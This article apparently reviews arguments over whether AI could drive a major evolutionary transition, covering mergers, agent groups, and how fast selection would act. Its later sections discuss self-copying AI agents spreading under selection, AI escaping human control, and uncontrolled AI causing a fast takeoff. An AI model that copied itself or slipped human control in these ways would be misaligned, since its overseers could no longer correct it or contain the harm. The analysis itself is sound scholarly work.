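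Families already hand down phones, apps and accounts, but this is a weak form of inheritance because children choose other apps and companies replace the underlying model for everyone at once. If every family gets the same new model, selection has fewer inherited differences between families to act on.

Companies might reproduce more easily than families. Businesses today don't normally produce offspring that closely resemble them. But if an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and knowledge, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new staff around it. Competition would then favour businesses that copied themselves well, and employees might keep their jobs only if they followed the AI's routines.

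Rainey also warns that creating AI would not guarantee humans control of such a partnership. In the eukaryotic cell, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes.

### AI as the latest merger

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, believes the transition has already begun. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, describes the history of life as a series of mergers between partners that came to depend on each other. He adds farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution to the series. In his account, coal and steam engines supplied energy to human society as mitochondria did to cells, and electrical networks resembled the first nervous systems. He considers AI a further step because complex thinking no longer takes place only in brains.

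His main evidence is our dependence on technology. In 1924, only half of American homes had electricity, so a weapon that destroyed electronics would not have been a catastrophe. Today it could stop water pumps, farms and transport across the country, and he expects mass deaths would follow.

But his chapter repeats the requirement that the joined units can replicate only as a whole. Modern society doesn't meet it, because people who can't survive without the electricity grid still have their own children. If dependence is enough, AI qualifies easily, but so do steam engines and electricity.

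Agüera y Arcas also argues that transitions are speeding up, because better learners become better at learning how to learn. His choice of events makes this hard to judge. He adds several changes from the last few centuries to a list with only a handful of entries for the first three billion years, so the recent ones are bound to look close together.

He does not expect another sharp break. He compares the first general-purpose language models to ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945. Computers improved enormously after ENIAC, but he calls such later progress a change "of degree, not of kind". *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which he co-wrote, describes the intelligence explosion as "already here", in people's work with AI and in growing groups of agents. Used this way, the term no longer implies a particular speed.

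### Do the parts become simpler?

Groups of AI agents might also make discoveries that a single agent would not. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, argue that AI will increasingly need new data rather than more practice on old data. An agent can create data by acting in the world, but it often settles into a routine and stops seeing anything new, as the lone learners did in Cook and colleagues' experiments. Other agents can prevent this by repeatedly changing the situation it faces. For example, AlphaStar reached the level of champions at the video game *StarCraft II* by training against several groups of opponents, each of which forced it to learn different strategies.

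Each kind of interaction has limits. In two-player contests, skilled opponents end up using only a few strategies. If inventing takes a lot of effort, agents may copy one another until hardly any of them invent. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues proposed, but had not built, a system that combines competition, social learning and larger groups that coordinate their members, so that each discovery creates the conditions for another.

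In the history of life, the members of a group tend to become simpler as the group becomes a higher-level individual. Mitochondria now rely on genes in the nucleus, and some insect castes have smaller brains. Clever, independent parts are useful but harder to control, and cancer is an example of what can happen when cells escape the body's control. A transition could therefore make the whole more capable at first but later leave it with fewer sources of new ideas.

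This could happen to a team of AI agents too. Suppose 100 agents each try a different approach to a problem, and each approach has a 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. If a coordinator allows only ten approaches, that chance falls to 18%, however many agents work on each one. The coordinator may still be worth having if the approaches need careful teamwork.

Human culture has partly avoided this problem, because people who specialise still move between groups and keep their general abilities. AI agents can do something similar, since one general model can fill many narrow roles when given different instructions. But developers may prefer small specialised models because they are cheaper to run.

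### How fast would a transition be?

*Transitions in cognitive evolution* describes major transitions as changes in inheritance and organisation that alter what later generations can evolve. Biologists don't define these transitions by their speed, and the changes can take a very long time to matter, as they did with eukaryotic cells.

If a transition works through natural selection, its speed depends heavily on the length of a generation. Suppose a new variant leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals. It would take about 145 generations, or ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.1), to grow from one in a million to half the population.

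| What reproduces | Assumed length of a generation | Time to reach half the population |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent that copies itself | 1 day | About 5 months |
| A business built around an AI system | 2 years | 290 years |
| A person with inherited AI | 25 years | About 3,600 years |

Rainey's clearest candidate for a transition would therefore be extremely slow by the standards of AI progress. By contrast, a company could train a far more capable model next year and release it to all its users in a day. That could be a large discontinuity, but it would not be a transition by Rainey's test, because nothing new would have reproduced.

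Self-copying agents could spread quickly, but natural selection would favour the agents that spread best, which need not be the most intelligent. Tierra's parasites succeeded by becoming shorter. Müller and colleagues make a similar point with rabies, a virus that manipulates animals vastly more complex than itself. Evolving AI could therefore be dangerous, and perhaps count as a transition, without any jump in general ability. Developers who select for ability directly will probably raise it faster than natural selection would.

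Boudry doubts that uncontrolled AI would lead to a fast takeoff. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades. But these opponents adapt at roughly similar speeds, and in a fast takeoff one side would improve much faster. He acknowledges one exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but expects well-behaved AI systems to help defend people against badly behaved ones. Müller and colleagues think that feedback could accelerate the process. They also caution against confident estimates of the timing, partly because AI companies reveal so little about their work.
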